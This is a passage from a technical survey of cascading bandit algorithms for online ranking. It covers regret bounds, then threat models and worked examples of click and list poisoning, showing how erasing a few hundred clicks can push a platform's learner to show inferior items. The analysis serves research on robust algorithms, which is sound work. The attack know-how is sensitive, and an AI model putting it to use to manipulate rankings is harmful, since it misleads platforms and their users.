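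The same experiment also tested a ranked bandit, an older method that runs a separate bandit algorithm for each position. Its regret was about three times that of CascadeKL-UCB. With 16 items and four positions, a ranked bandit keeps 64 estimates instead of 16 (own arithmetic), and what it learns about an item in first place doesn't help it judge the same item in second. In theory, it is also guaranteed only a fraction 1 − 1/e, or 63 per cent, of the best possible reward. A ranked bandit doesn't need items to attract users independently, but the simulated items did, which favoured the cascading bandit.

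Zoghi and colleagues were more worried about wrong click models and designed BatchRank, an algorithm that provably learns the best list under both the cascade and position-based models. It shows the items it is comparing equally often and at random positions, so that position affects them all alike, and then compares their click rates. It does not try to infer which items a user examined. Once the evidence separates a better group from a worse one, BatchRank splits the positions between the two groups and repeats the procedure within each. In their experiments on web search queries, it was more robust than CascadeKL-UCB.

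### Worst-case regret

The bounds above depend on the gaps and become useless as a gap approaches zero. Kveton and colleagues therefore asked for a guarantee that holds whatever the attraction probabilities are. Vial and colleagues provided one, showing that the best achievable worst-case regret is √(TL), up to logarithmic factors, regardless of the list length K. A longer list means more good items to identify but also more feedback per round, and in the worst case these effects cancel. Earlier results had left the role of K unclear because the upper bounds grew with K while the lower bound shrank.

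CascadeKL-UCB achieves this rate, but CascadeUCB1 has regret of order √(TLK) on some problems. In an ordinary bandit the two kinds of confidence bound have the same worst-case rate, so the difference comes from the cascade. Vial and colleagues explain it with a rough calculation. Suppose the good items have attraction p and the others p − Δ, with p at most 1/K. Users seldom find anything to click, so they examine most of the list, about K items. CascadeUCB1 needs on the order of 1/Δ² examinations to rule out each poor item, which gives a regret of about L/Δ. The regret also can't exceed ΔTK, which is what the learner would lose if every item it showed were poor. The worst case is the gap Δ that makes these two limits equal, where both are √(TLK).

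An algorithm that accounts for the low variance of rare clicks needs only about p/Δ² examinations. With p = 1/K, the first limit drops to L/(KΔ), and the two limits are equal at √(TL). For lists of ten, the rates differ by a factor of about three (own arithmetic).

The proof that CascadeUCB1 falls short assumes a catalogue with at least 800 times as many items as places in the list. But in simulations with only 100 items, the regret of CascadeUCB1 still grew with K, while that of CascadeKL-UCB and another variance-aware algorithm did not. These results differ from those of 2015, where longer lists reduced regret, because Kveton and colleagues held the attraction probabilities fixed as K grew, while Vial and colleagues lowered them in proportion to 1/K. Since click rates are usually low in practice, CascadeKL-UCB seems the better default of the two 2015 algorithms.

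### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling explores through random draws instead of optimistic estimates. The learner keeps a probability distribution over each item's attraction, draws one value from each, and shows the K items with the highest draws. In the simplest version, this is a Beta distribution, which narrows as observations accumulate. In the worked example, B has 15 clicks in 50 examinations and C has 6 in 30. With these counts, CascadeUCB1 always ranks C above B because C's bound is higher. Under Thompson sampling, C's draw beats B's in roughly one round in six (own arithmetic).

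Chueng, Zhong and Tan (2018), in *Thompson Sampling Algorithms for Cascading Bandits*, noted that Thompson sampling had outperformed UCB methods in practice but lacked comparable guarantees. They proved that the Beta version has regret of order (L − K) log T / Δ for large T, where Δ is the smallest gap between a good item and a poor one. They describe this as matching the 2015 lower bound, but the two match only if click rates are treated as constants. As with CascadeUCB1, a bound of this form can be about K times too high when attraction probabilities are near 1/K.

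Their own algorithm, TS-Cascade, draws one normally distributed number in each round and applies it to every item, scaled by that item's uncertainty. When the number is positive, the algorithm favours items with little data, as an upper confidence bound would, and when it is negative, the algorithm avoids them. Its worst-case bound is of order √(TLK), ignoring logarithmic factors. Vial and colleagues later showed that this is √K times the optimum. They suggest revisiting Thompson sampling with variance in mind.

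### Large catalogues, changing tastes and unequal exposure

Regret that grows with L is a serious problem for a shop with a million products, where observing each one even once would take a million rounds. *Cascading Bandits for Large-Scale Recommendation Problems* (2016) addresses this by assuming that an item's attraction probability is a weighted sum of d known features, such as a film's genre scores, with the same unknown weights for all items. The learner then estimates d weights instead of L probabilities, so a click on one item also changes the estimates for similar ones.

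Vial and colleagues tested this on about 4,000 films from the MovieLens dataset, using 20 features and lists of four and counting a rating above three stars as attraction. Their variance-aware algorithm had less than 66 per cent of the regret of the 2016 algorithm they compared it with. For large T, its regret is at most of order √(Td(d + K)), up to logarithmic factors, regardless of the number of items. The approach assumes that the features predict attraction, so it will wrongly estimate the attraction of an item that users like for reasons the features miss.

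The standard algorithms also assume that tastes never change. Suppose an item has had a click rate of 0.4 over 10,000 examinations and its true attraction then drops to 0.1. Its average click rate will take another 20,000 examinations to fall to 0.2 (own arithmetic). Li considers tastes that stay constant for a while and then change abruptly at unknown moments. His CascadeDUCB algorithm gives older observations less weight, while his CascadeSWUCB uses only observations from a sliding window of recent rounds. He proves that both come within a logarithmic factor of the lowest possible regret for this setting. His CascadeHybrid addresses near-duplicates by choosing items for both their relevance and the range of topics they cover.

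A learner that quickly finds the best K items then shows little else, which may be bad for whoever supplies the rest. Mansoury, Mobasher and van Hoof (2024), in *Mitigating Exposure Bias in Online Learning to Rank Recommendation*, found that cascading bandits with item features do not correct this imbalance over time, despite their exploration. They propose weighting the reward by position, so that a click far down the list counts for more than one at the top. With the logarithmic version of their weights, a click in tenth place counts about three and a half times as much as a click in first (own arithmetic). On two real-world datasets, exposure became more even with little or no loss of accuracy. However, the learner's estimates no longer measure attraction, because the plain cascade model treats a click on an examined item the same in every position.

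### Richer and noisier feedback

Two papers from October 2026 change what the learner observes. *Ranking Bandits for Carousel Interfaces with Observable Browsing Depth* (2026) considers interfaces that record how far a user has browsed. A cascading bandit has to infer this from the click, but with a direct record, the learner can update its estimates for only the positions it displayed.

Kaluguri and Karamchandani (2026), in *Cascading Bandits with Noisy Observations*, study the opposite case, where the signal that ends the cascade may be wrong. Their motivating example is a chain of language models in which a lightweight module scores each model's answer and either accepts it or passes the question to the next model. The module may accept a bad answer (a false positive) or reject a good one (a false negative), at rates that differ between models.

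False negatives alone do little harm, because the learner can still rank the items by how often they produce a positive signal, and the regret is still of order (L − K) log T. False positives are worse, because they end the cascade without success. Suppose model X is right half the time, but the scorer also accepts half of its wrong answers, while model Y is right 40 per cent of the time and the scorer never misjudges it. X produces more positive signals and more correct answers, but the chain succeeds 60 per cent of the time with X first and 70 per cent with Y first (own arithmetic). When error rates differ like this, no score for individual items always selects the best list, so the learner has to compare combinations. Kaluguri and Karamchandani do this with dynamic programming, but their regret guarantee is weaker, of order LK log T. If later positions also cost more, the computing time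 grows exponentially with the number of items, which limits the method to small pools.

The errors in this model are random and occur at fixed rates, and the learner finds out the true outcome of the item that ended the cascade. An adversary who falsifies clicks can choose which ones to change, and the learner never sees what the user really did. *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2025) and *Online Learning to Rank under Corruption* (2025) therefore modify the learning algorithms.

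## What counts as reward manipulation

Any proof about attacks on a learner requires a threat model, which specifies what the adversary sees, what they may change, what they want and how their changes are counted. Papers on cascading bandits use several threat models, and a result proved under one may fail under another.

### What the adversary sees

In *Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Click Feedback*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2023) assume that the adversary sees each round's list and the position of the user's click, then decides what to report. The learner receives only that report. In *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions*, the adversary also knows which other items would have attracted the user, including items the user never saw. This is a strong assumption about a real attacker, but it suits a paper on defence because an algorithm that withstands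 this adversary also withstands weaker ones.

*Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) introduced the idea of a bandit with partly corrupted rewards, for the ordinary problem with one arm per round. The adversary knows the past and the probability that the learner will choose each arm, but must fix its changes to the rewards before the learner draws an arm. This keeps the choice hidden from the adversary only if the learner randomizes, as Thompson sampling does. CascadeUCB1 doesn't randomize, so anyone with its past data can compute its next list unless there are ties.

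*Learning Product Rankings Robust to Fake Users* (Golrezaei, Manshadi and colleagues, 2020) models fake users instead of altered reports. An adversary who knows the history chooses up to F of the T visitors to be fake, and the platform can't tell them from real customers. Each fake visitor either clicks one product or clicks nothing and leaves at a position the adversary chooses. The effect on the learner is much the same as with altered reports, since up to F of the T reports it receives are false.

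The least informed adversary, in *Observation-Free Attacks on Online Learning to Rank* (Chattopadhyay, Karamchandani and Moharir, 2025), is a group of users who know nothing about anyone else's clicks. But each member sees the list on their own screen, and to plan the attack, the group needs to know the size of the catalogue, the length of the list, the number of rounds and a lower bound on the attraction of the items it wants to promote.

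### False clicks and false lists

*Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Stochastic Click Models* (Wang, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes click poisoning from list poisoning. In click poisoning, the adversary changes the feedback before the learner receives it. In list poisoning, the adversary changes the list before the user sees it. The clicks are then genuine, but the learner credits them to the wrong items because it treats them as responses to its own list.

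In the earlier list A, B, C, the items have attraction probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. An adversary who wants A removed can use list poisoning to show users an unappealing item Z, with attraction probability 0.02, in A's place. Users then click the top position in 2 per cent of rounds, and the learner treats this as evidence about A. Its observations of B and C remain correct, because the users who reached those items did examine them.

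With click poisoning, the adversary could delete every click on A. The learner then records A as rejected in every round, and also records B and C as rejected by the half of users who clicked A and never looked further. B's average comes out at 0.15 instead of 0.3, and C's at 0.08 instead of 0.2 (own arithmetic). If the adversary wanted to promote C, the deletions would lower the estimate for their own target. Wang and colleagues use a similar example to show why attacks on ordinary bandits, which typically lower the rewards of every arm except the target, don't carry over easily to rankings.

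List poisoning avoids this side effect, and the adversary doesn't need to know which click model users follow. But it requires control over what users see and a supply of bad items. Wang and colleagues assume that the adversary has added 2K − 1 items to the catalogue (nine for lists of five), all less attractive than anything already in it. List poisoning can also require more changes than deleting clicks. In the example, the adversary has to replace A every time the learner lists it, but would have to delete a click only when users click A, which they do in half of the rounds.

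### Noise, changing tastes and altered items

Random errors in the clicks tend to cancel out, but an adversary can push them all in the same direction. Suppose users examine an item 10,000 times and its attraction probability is 0.3. Chance typically moves the average click rate by about 0.005, and by less with more data. An adversary who deletes one click in ten lowers the average by 0.03, and more data will not reduce this error if the deletions continue at the same rate (own arithmetic).

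A real change in taste is harder to tell apart from manipulation, because both change an item's click rate and the cause can't be identified from clicks alone. Golrezaei and colleagues describe changing tastes as a moving target, which the learner should follow, and fake users as a temporary displacement of a fixed target, which it should ignore. An algorithm designed to handle one may therefore handle the other badly. Li's sliding-window algorithm, for instance, is probably easier to mislead during an attack because it relies on fewer observations, though it also forgets the false clicks afterwards.

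The formal definition of corruption does not depend on intent, so a guarantee against corruption covers more than manipulation. Lykouris and colleagues include the case of a restaurant that becomes less appealing for a while because of construction next door. Nobody is deceiving the learner, but the feedback counts as corruption because it departs from the model's fixed probabilities.

Changing the item itself is not reward manipulation. A seller who replaces a product's photograph with a better one raises the product's attraction probability, and the extra clicks correctly reflect the new value. If the photograph is misleading, customers may be worse off, but the learner's estimate of attraction is still right. *Robust Stochastic Linear Contextual Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks* (2021) also separates attacks on rewards from attacks on context, in which the adversary leaves the reward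 alone and falsifies the features that describe an item to the learner. Context attacks could affect cascading bandits that use item features, but not CascadeUCB1 or CascadeKL-UCB, which don't use them.

### What a valid forgery looks like

A cascading bandit takes as feedback either a click at one of the K positions or no click. Zuo and colleagues therefore require that the altered feedback contain only zeros and ones, with at most one 1. Wang and colleagues impose the same limit because a second click is impossible under the cascade model and would reveal the manipulation.

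The table shows what an adversary can do with a list of five items, A to E, when the user actually clicked C. The entries are the five zeros and ones in the report.

| Report to the learner | Entries changed | What the learner records |
|---|---|---|
| Click on C (true) | 0 | A and B rejected, C clicked |
| No click | 1 | All five rejected |
| Click on A | 2 | A clicked, nothing about the others |
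| Click on E | 2 | A, B, C and D rejected, E clicked |
| Clicks on C and E | 1 | Invalid |

An adversary who wants to promote E has to remove the click on C as well as add one on E. The learner then also records a rejection of D, which the user never examined. Moving the click up to A instead removes the learner's true observations of B and C.

The constraint also rules out some older attack methods. Zuo and colleagues explain that earlier attacks on bandits calculated a real number to subtract from each reward. If that number is 0.4, no valid report can show the reduced click. Deleting the whole click may be a larger change than needed, while leaving it may keep an unwanted item in the list. The number may also exceed 1, which is impossible to subtract when the reward is a single click. Their own attack chooses its changes so that every report remains valid.

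A valid report is one that a real user could have produced, but a series of valid reports can still be suspicious. If half the users who examine an item normally click it, the chance that twenty in a row examine it without clicking is about one in a million (own arithmetic). An invalid report doesn't prove fraud on a real site, because users sometimes click more than one result.

Papers on defence can drop the constraint that changes to feedback must be valid, since a defence against arbitrary changes also protects against valid ones. For example, *Online Learning to Rank under Corruption* allows the adversary to change an item's feedback by any real number.

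### What counts as success

Zuo and colleagues count an attack as successful if the target item is in the list in T − o(T) rounds and the attack cost is o(T), where o(T) is any quantity whose share of T shrinks to zero as T grows. The target must therefore appear in nearly every round, while the adversary changes almost nothing relative to the length of the run. The adversary picks K − 1 other items at random to fill the rest of the list. Chattopadhyay and colleagues allow up to K targets, all of which must be in the list in nearly every round.

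Wang and colleagues require the target to be in first place in T − o(T) rounds. This is stricter, especially in the cascade model, where the order of the list doesn't affect the expected reward, so a learner can have low regret without ever settling on an order. If it shuffled the same five items at random in each round, a target among them would be in every list but in first place only a fifth of the time, so the attack would succeed only by the first definition. The difference matters to whoever is promoting the item, because it gets more clicks in first place.

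*Adversarial Attacks on Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandits* (Balasubramanian, Li and colleagues, 2023) defines the goal in terms of whole lists. The adversary has a set of acceptable lists, and the attack succeeds if the learner shows a list from this set in nearly all rounds. If the set consists of every list containing the target, this goal matches that of Zuo and colleagues.

Papers on defence usually don't assume that the attacker has a particular goal. Golrezaei and colleagues prove guarantees that hold whatever the fake users are trying to achieve, and they measure the damage as regret. They count only real customers' clicks because fake clicks don't benefit the platform. Including fake clicks would change the regret by at most F.

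Promoting a poor item also normally causes linear regret. Suppose A, B and C are the best three items and an attack replaces C with an item of attraction 0.02. The probability of any click falls from 0.72 to 0.657, a loss of 63,000 clicks over a million rounds (own arithmetic). But if the target is already one of the K best items, keeping it in the list need not cause any regret.

### Why the cost must be sublinear

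An adversary who can falsify a fixed share of the reports forever can mislead almost any learner. If they falsify every report, the algorithm has no real data to learn from. If they falsify a smaller share, the averages still settle on wrong values, and the algorithm misranks two items when the error exceeds the gap between them. We therefore learn little about an algorithm from an attack that succeeds by falsifying a number of reports proportional to the number of rounds.

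If the number of false reports grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, they become a negligible share of the data, yet the wrong list stays in place. This suggests a weakness in how the algorithm collects or uses its observations. In an experiment with film ratings, Chattopadhyay and colleagues falsified 11,265 of 500,000 rounds, or 2.3 per cent. The number needed grows with the logarithm of T, so a run ten times as long would take about 13,200 false rounds, or 0.26 per cent (own arithmetic).

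An attack with sublinear cost can still require many false rounds. That experiment took more than 11,000, even with only ten films and lists of three. Balasubramanian and colleagues also point out that if the analysis treats every possible list as a separate arm, the cost can grow slowly with T but exponentially with the number of items. They therefore require an attack to have a cost sublinear in T and to succeed within a number of rounds that is polynomial in the number of items.

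### Two ways to count the changes

The attack cost counts changes to the feedback that the learner actually uses. If rₜ(k) is the true entry for position k in round t, and a tilde marks the altered value, it is

$$\text{attack cost} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \bigl|\tilde r_t(k) - r_t(k)\bigr|.$$

The corruption level of Lykouris and colleagues takes the largest change to any arm in each round, whether or not the learner chose that arm, and adds up these maxima. With items in place of arms, and xₜ(e) for whether item e would attract the user in round t, it is

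$$\text{corruption level} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_{e \in E} \bigl|\tilde x_t(e) - x_t(e)\bigr|.$$

The two papers on cascading bandits with corrupted clicks use an intermediate definition, which takes the maximum only over the items in the displayed list. With valid reports, this equals the number of falsified rounds, so it is close to Golrezaei and colleagues' count of fake users, as *Online Learning to Rank under Corruption* notes.

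| What the paper counts | Moving a click up the list | Changing an item that isn't in the list | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed entries in the feedback | 2 | 0 | Zuo and colleagues; Wang and colleagues; Balasubramanian and colleagues |
| Falsified rounds | 1 | 0 | Golrezaei and colleagues; Chattopadhyay and colleagues |
| Largest change in the displayed list | 1 | 0 | *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions*; *Online Learning to Rank under Corruption* |
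| Largest change to any arm | 1 | 1 | Lykouris and colleagues |

For valid click poisoning, the first three counts differ by at most a factor of two, because a false report changes either one entry or two (own arithmetic). The framework of Balasubramanian and colleagues complicates this, because its adversary can change only the outcomes of items the user examined. If the user clicks the top item and the adversary deletes that click, the items below it remain unobserved, but a learner that receives only the click position would record them all as rejected.

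The number of manipulated rewards can be much larger when the adversary must act before the learner chooses its list, a difference that Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024) explain in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*. Suppose a learner puts item A, with attraction 0.5, at the top of its list in 1 per cent of a million rounds, chosen at random. An adversary who sees the list first can hide A's appeal by deleting about 5,000 clicks. One who acts before the learner chooses must suppress A in every round in which it would have attracted the user, about 500,000 in all (own arithmetic), even though the learner receives the same false feedback in both cases.

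This difference depends on the learner's randomness. If the adversary can predict the list, they can change rewards only in the rounds that matter, and the corruption level in the example also falls to about 5,000. Lykouris and colleagues make this point about deterministic algorithms in general, and it applies to CascadeUCB1. Not every paper on defence uses the larger count. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2020) counts only changes to the chosen arm's reward and lets the adversary see the choice first. Readers therefore need to know which changes a guarantee counts before they can interpret it.

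### Click fraud in practice

The standard example is click fraud in online advertising, where the false feedback can consist entirely of missing clicks. Lykouris and colleagues describe bots that repeatedly run searches that trigger an advertisement and then don't click it. This makes the advertisement's click rate look low, so a competitor's advertisement replaces it.

Golrezaei and colleagues cite press reports from 2018 and 2019 that firms known as click farms used fake users to click on chosen products in online marketplaces, and that some Amazon sellers paid $10,000 a month to companies that promised top positions. These reports are evidence that sellers will pay to manipulate rankings, but they are several years old and don't show how often the manipulation worked. *Online Learning to Rank under Corruption* calls such manipulation pervasive in deployed systems but gives no figures.

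None of these papers documents an attack on a deployed cascading bandit. They describe fraud in advertising and marketplaces generally, without identifying the ranking algorithm involved. Their attacks on cascading bandits are simulations that use synthetic data or datasets such as MovieLens. The results are evidence that the algorithms are vulnerable, but not that anyone has exploited them.

### Coordinated clicking as collective action

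Chattopadhyay and colleagues argue that some coordinated clicking may be legitimate. A ranking algorithm that learns only from clicks neglects items that attract few of them, whatever their other merits. A group of ordinary users could agree to click on socially beneficial but unattractive items to promote them. They call this a form of "algorithmic collective action", in which people influence a learning system by coordinating the data they give it.

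The learner can't make this distinction. If one group promotes a public health notice and another promotes a seller's poor product using the same strategy, their clicks look the same, and an algorithm that resists one group will resist the other. In both cases, other users are worse off because they get a list they find less attractive. Whether that is justified depends on how valuable the promoted content is and who gets to decide its value, and regret doesn't measure either of these.

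An ordinary group also probably could not carry out this particular attack. The attack starts in the first round of learning, and the group has to supply every report until the attack ends, which in the film experiment means 11,265 reports in a row. On a real service, other users' genuine clicks would be mixed in with the group's.

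## Why a few false clicks can change the list

CascadeUCB1 achieves low regret by soon giving up on items that look poor. An adversary can exploit this by making good items look poor, so that the learner gives up on those too. The argument has four premises:

1. The learner's choices depend on its users only through the click average and the count it keeps for each item.
2. An efficient learner examines an item that looks poor only about log T times in T rounds.
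3. The adversary therefore needs to falsify only those few examinations.
4. Once an item has dropped out of the list, the learner gathers little evidence that could correct the error.

If all four conditions hold, the attack cost grows with log T, while the wrong list stays in place for nearly all of the T rounds.

### An example with four items

Suppose a catalogue contains four items, A, B, C and D, with attraction probabilities 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, and the learner shows two at a time. The best list is A and B. An adversary who wants the learner to show C and D erases every click on A or B before the learner receives it.

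A's average then stays at 0, so its upper confidence bound consists of the margin alone. The bounds of C and D are very likely to be at least as high as their true attraction probabilities, which means at least 0.2. Once A's margin is below 0.2, both C and D rank above it and fill the list. The learner can therefore examine A only while

$$\sqrt{\frac{1.5\ln T}{n(A)}} \ge 0.2, \qquad\text{that is, while}\qquad n(A) \le \frac{1.5\ln T}{0.04}.$$

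For 100,000 rounds, the limit is 432 examinations each for A and B. Users would have clicked A in half of its examinations and B in 40 per cent, so the adversary erases about 389 clicks in total. The table shows how slowly this total grows with the number of rounds (own arithmetic).

| Rounds | Most examinations of A or of B | Clicks erased | Share of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 432 | 389 | 0.39% |
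| 1,000,000 | 518 | 466 | 0.047% |
| 10,000,000 | 604 | 544 | 0.0054% |

The number of clicks the service loses grows much faster than the number erased. A list of A and B gets a click from 70 per cent of users, and a list of C and D from 44 per cent. Showing C and D instead of A and B loses the service up to 26,000 clicks over 100,000 rounds, about 67 for each click erased. Over a million rounds it loses up to 260,000, or about 560 for each click erased (this report's own arithmetic).

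These figures are approximate. D's bound is somewhat above 0.2 because it includes D's own margin, so the learner drops A and B sooner, after roughly 370 examinations each in the first case (own arithmetic). The calculation also counts the false records of A and B separately and assumes the erased clicks do not affect the estimates for C and D, neither of which is quite true in the cascade model. It further assumes that the adversary is present from the first round and can alter any report.

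### Earlier attacks on ordinary bandits

The idea comes from the ordinary bandit problem, in which the learner chooses one arm per round. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) considers an attacker who sees the chosen arm and its reward, then changes the reward. Suppose first that the attacker knows every arm's mean reward. Whenever the learner chooses an arm that is better than the target, the attacker subtracts slightly more than the gap between the two arms' means. The target now appears to be the best arm. If the learner's regret is logarithmic, it will choose the other arms only about log T times in T rounds. The attacker changes rewards only in those rounds, so the total change is also of order log T.

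A real attacker would not know the means. Subtracting the same amount from every other arm works only if that amount exceeds the largest gap, since otherwise some arm still looks better than the target. Jun and colleagues' attack on UCB instead estimates what is needed as it goes along. Each time the learner chooses another arm i, the attacker subtracts just enough to ensure that

$$\text{recorded average of } i \;\le\; \text{average of target} - 2\beta - \Delta_0.$$

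Here β is a confidence margin for the target's mean and Δ₀ is a gap that the attacker chooses. The learner returns to arm i only when its own exploration margin exceeds Δ₀. For rewards with noise level σ, this happens at most about 9σ² log T / Δ₀² times. In one simulation with two arms and ten million rounds, the attacked learner chose the worse arm in all but two rounds. Without the attack, it chose that arm 156 times.

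That result is more extreme than anything possible with clicks, because the attacker could lower a reward by any amount. A very large reduction near the start can stop the algorithm from choosing an arm for millions of rounds. If the attacker knows T in advance, widening the gap Δ₀ in this way reduces the total change they must make to rewards to order √(log T). *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (2020) gives an attack with the same rate and proves a lower bound showing that little further reduction is possible.

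An average of clicks can't fall below 0, so in the four-item example the adversary can't make A look worse than D by more than D's attraction probability, 0.2. The 0.04 in the formula is the square of this number. If D's attraction probability were 0.1, the limit on examinations would be four times as high, at 1,727 (own arithmetic). Zuo and colleagues note that the original proof doesn't cover clicks, because clicks limit the size of each reduction.

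Liu and Shroff (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, extended the attack to any algorithm with logarithmic regret, even if the attacker doesn't know which algorithm the learner uses. The attacker records the true rewards, uses them to estimate how far each arm exceeds the target, and subtracts that amount plus an allowance for uncertainty. Liu and Shroff conclude that no bandit algorithm can be both good and robust to such an attack. Their attacker acts after seeing the learner's choice and can change the reward by any amount. Liu and Shroff note that Lykouris and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion for an attacker who must act before seeing that choice.

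An attacker can also control UCB without changing the rewards. In *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits*, Liu and Lai (2020) let the attacker change which arm is pulled after the learner chooses one, much as list poisoning changes the list that users see. The attacker does not need to know the arms' mean rewards, and the number of changed actions grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

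### What the learner knows about its users

CascadeUCB1 and CascadeKL-UCB satisfy the first premise by design. Their bounds depend only on an item's average, its count and the round number. Two histories with the same averages and counts therefore produce the same bounds, even if one history's clicks came from thousands of people and the other's came from a single source within a few minutes.

Liu and Shroff show why this makes algorithms based on averages easy to attack. In their example, a news site updates its algorithm overnight, and an attacker can edit the day's records before the update. If rewards can take any value, the attacker can move any average to any level by changing the rewards used to calculate it. There is therefore always a set of changes that puts the target first, and standard optimization software can find the smallest one.

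The experiment used five arms and ran 1,000 trials, always with the worst arm as the target. In each trial, the attacker edited the records after 1,000 rounds so that the learner would choose the target next. Every attack succeeded. Measured by the square root of the summed squares, the changes were less than 10 per cent of the recorded rewards for epsilon-greedy, less than 5 per cent for Thompson sampling and less than 2 per cent for UCB.

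The result for Thompson sampling is informative because that algorithm draws values at random instead of comparing averages directly. *Data Poisoning Attacks in Contextual Bandits* (Ma, Jun and colleagues, 2018) shows a similar weakness in algorithms that also consider the situation, such as who the user is. An attacker could make the learner choose a particular arm in a particular situation by slightly changing past rewards.

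Replacing the averages with a more sophisticated summary of the same rewards is therefore unlikely to solve the problem. The first premise would not hold for a learner that had some independent evidence, such as where the clicks came from or human judgements of the items, but CascadeUCB1 uses neither.

### Why efficient learners are cheap to mislead

The second premise follows from low regret. Each time a learner chooses an arm that is worse than the best by Δ, it loses Δ. If its total regret is at most C log T for some constant C, it can choose that arm at most C log T / Δ times. Jun and colleagues use this argument for every algorithm with logarithmic regret.

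In the cascade model, the corresponding limit for CascadeUCB1 applies to how often users examine a poor item, and the learner may list the item more often than that. If A appears below C, for instance, only 70 per cent of users reach it, so 432 examinations would take about 617 rounds (own arithmetic). The attack therefore takes longer to succeed, but the adversary doesn't have to erase any more clicks, because a user who stops at C never clicks on A.

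A learner that explores more efficiently is cheaper to mislead. CascadeKL-UCB, for instance, rules out poor items after fewer examinations than CascadeUCB1. For an item with no recorded clicks, its bound stays at or above 0.2 only while

$$n(A)\,\ln\frac{1}{1-0.2} \le \ln T + 3\ln\ln T.$$

With 100,000 rounds, this allows about 84 examinations each of A and B, so the adversary must erase only about 76 clicks instead of 389 (own arithmetic). Liu and Shroff found the same tendency in simulations of ordinary bandits. Their attack required less reward manipulation against Thompson sampling and epsilon-greedy than against UCB, which they attribute to UCB's continued exploration.

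More exploration would force the adversary to falsify more feedback. A learner that always tests randomly chosen items in 1 per cent of rounds would run 10,000 tests in a million rounds and 100,000 in ten million, and the number the adversary has to falsify would grow in proportion. But the learner would have linear regret even without an attack, because it would never stop testing items it had already identified as poor.

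The adversary can't expect a learner that performs well on every problem to ignore A forever after a fixed number of false reports. Lai and Robbins showed, in a result that Kveton and colleagues use for their lower bound, that such a learner must keep returning to poor items at a logarithmic rate. If the weakest item in the best list has attraction 0.2, the formula gives about 52 examinations in 100,000 rounds for an item that never receives a click (own arithmetic). This is a rough guide, since the result strictly applies only to very long runs.

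### Lowering rivals and raising the target

Whether the third premise holds depends on which items' rewards the attacker falsifies. Jun and colleagues compare lowering the rewards of the other arms with raising those of the target. If raising the target's rewards succeeds, the learner chooses it in nearly every round, and the attacker has to alter the reward each time to maintain the false average, so the total alteration grows linearly in T. Lowering the other arms' rewards requires fewer alterations as it succeeds, because the learner chooses those arms less often.

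In the four-item example, the adversary would have to raise C's average from 0.3 to 0.5 to make it look as attractive as A. If C were at the top of the list for 100,000 rounds, this would take 20,000 false clicks, while removing both A and B would take 389 erased clicks (own arithmetic).

The adversary alters few reports, but they include every click on A and B. Erasing clicks at random would have almost no effect. If A is at the top in all 100,000 rounds and gets 50,000 clicks, erasing 389 of them lowers its average only from 0.5 to 0.496 (own arithmetic).

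An adversary therefore needs to be able to intercept any report about the rival items. Jun and colleagues argue that this is realistic because large services often choose items, collect rewards and update the algorithm in separate parts of the system, and an attacker could alter the data as it passes between them. Such an attacker would be someone with access to the service's internal systems, or perhaps malware on them, rather than a click farm. Fake users can add false reports but can't erase real users' clicks. To lower A's average from 0.5 to 0.2, they would have to examine it three times without clicking for every two examinations by real users (own arithmetic).

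### Side effects in the cascade

In an ordinary bandit, changing one arm's reward doesn't affect the data on the other arms. In the cascade model, erasing a click also falsely records the items below the clicked one as rejected. Wang and colleagues give this as a reason why attacks designed for ordinary bandits may fail against rankings. The size of the effect depends on which items are in the list and their order.

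The table shows four cases from the earlier example, in which the adversary wants to promote C and D. The user clicks A in every case.

| List | Report to the learner | What the learner records | Effect on the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, D | No click | A and D rejected | Lowers the rival but also the target |
| D, A | No click | D and A rejected | Lowers only the rival, because the user really did reject D |
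| A, B | No click | A and B rejected | Lowers two rivals with one change |
| C, A | Click on C | C clicked, A not observed | Raises the target but leaves the rival's estimate unchanged |

In the first case, the adversary could have to alter considerably more clicks. Half of the users who see A above D click A and never reach D. If the adversary erases those clicks, D appears to attract only 10 per cent of users instead of 20. If the learner had only this evidence about D, it could keep examining A until A's margin fell below 0.1. That takes up to 1,727 examinations instead of 432 (own arithmetic).

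Putting the item with the highest bound first limits this problem. A never seems to get a click, so it soon drops below D. From then on, users reach A only after rejecting D, so erasing a click on A creates no false record for D. The reverse order reduced regret in Kveton and colleagues' experiments, but it would keep A above D, and the damage would continue for as long as the two appeared together.

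The third case helps the adversary. When A is above B, erasing a click on A also records a rejection of B, which the user never examined. To make both items look rejected every time, the adversary has to erase an average of 0.7 clicks per round that shows this list. If users examined A and B separately, the adversary would have to erase an average of 0.9 clicks per pair of examinations (own arithmetic).

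In the last case, the false click hides information that the adversary would prefer the learner to have. Moving the click from A to C raises C's average but doesn't increase A's count, so A's margin doesn't shrink and the learner still has a reason to list A again. Erasing the click would have changed one entry instead of two and given the learner evidence against A.

These side effects also complicate proofs. The attack on ordinary bandits with known means works because the altered rewards still form a valid bandit problem, to which the learner's regret guarantee applies. Erasing clicks in a cascade sets the attraction of A and B to 0, but it also makes the apparent attraction of C and D depend on which items are above them, which violates the guarantee's assumptions. A proof for cascading bandits must therefore account for the side effects explicitly or use an attack that avoids them.

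### Whether honest clicks correct the error

If the adversary stops once C and D are in the lead, honest users' clicks eventually restore A and B to the list, because most users are honest.

Suppose the adversary in the example stops after 100,000 rounds, when the learner has recorded about 370 rejections of A. A's margin keeps growing slowly, and after roughly 3,000 more rounds its bound again exceeds D's. The learner then lists A, and because A's true attraction is 0.5, a user who examines it has an even chance of clicking. A single click raises A's bound by about as much as eight rejections would lower it. Eight rejections in a row are unlikely, so A will probably stay in the list and continue to rise. If the first user doesn't click, A gets another chance a few thousand rounds later (own arithmetic).

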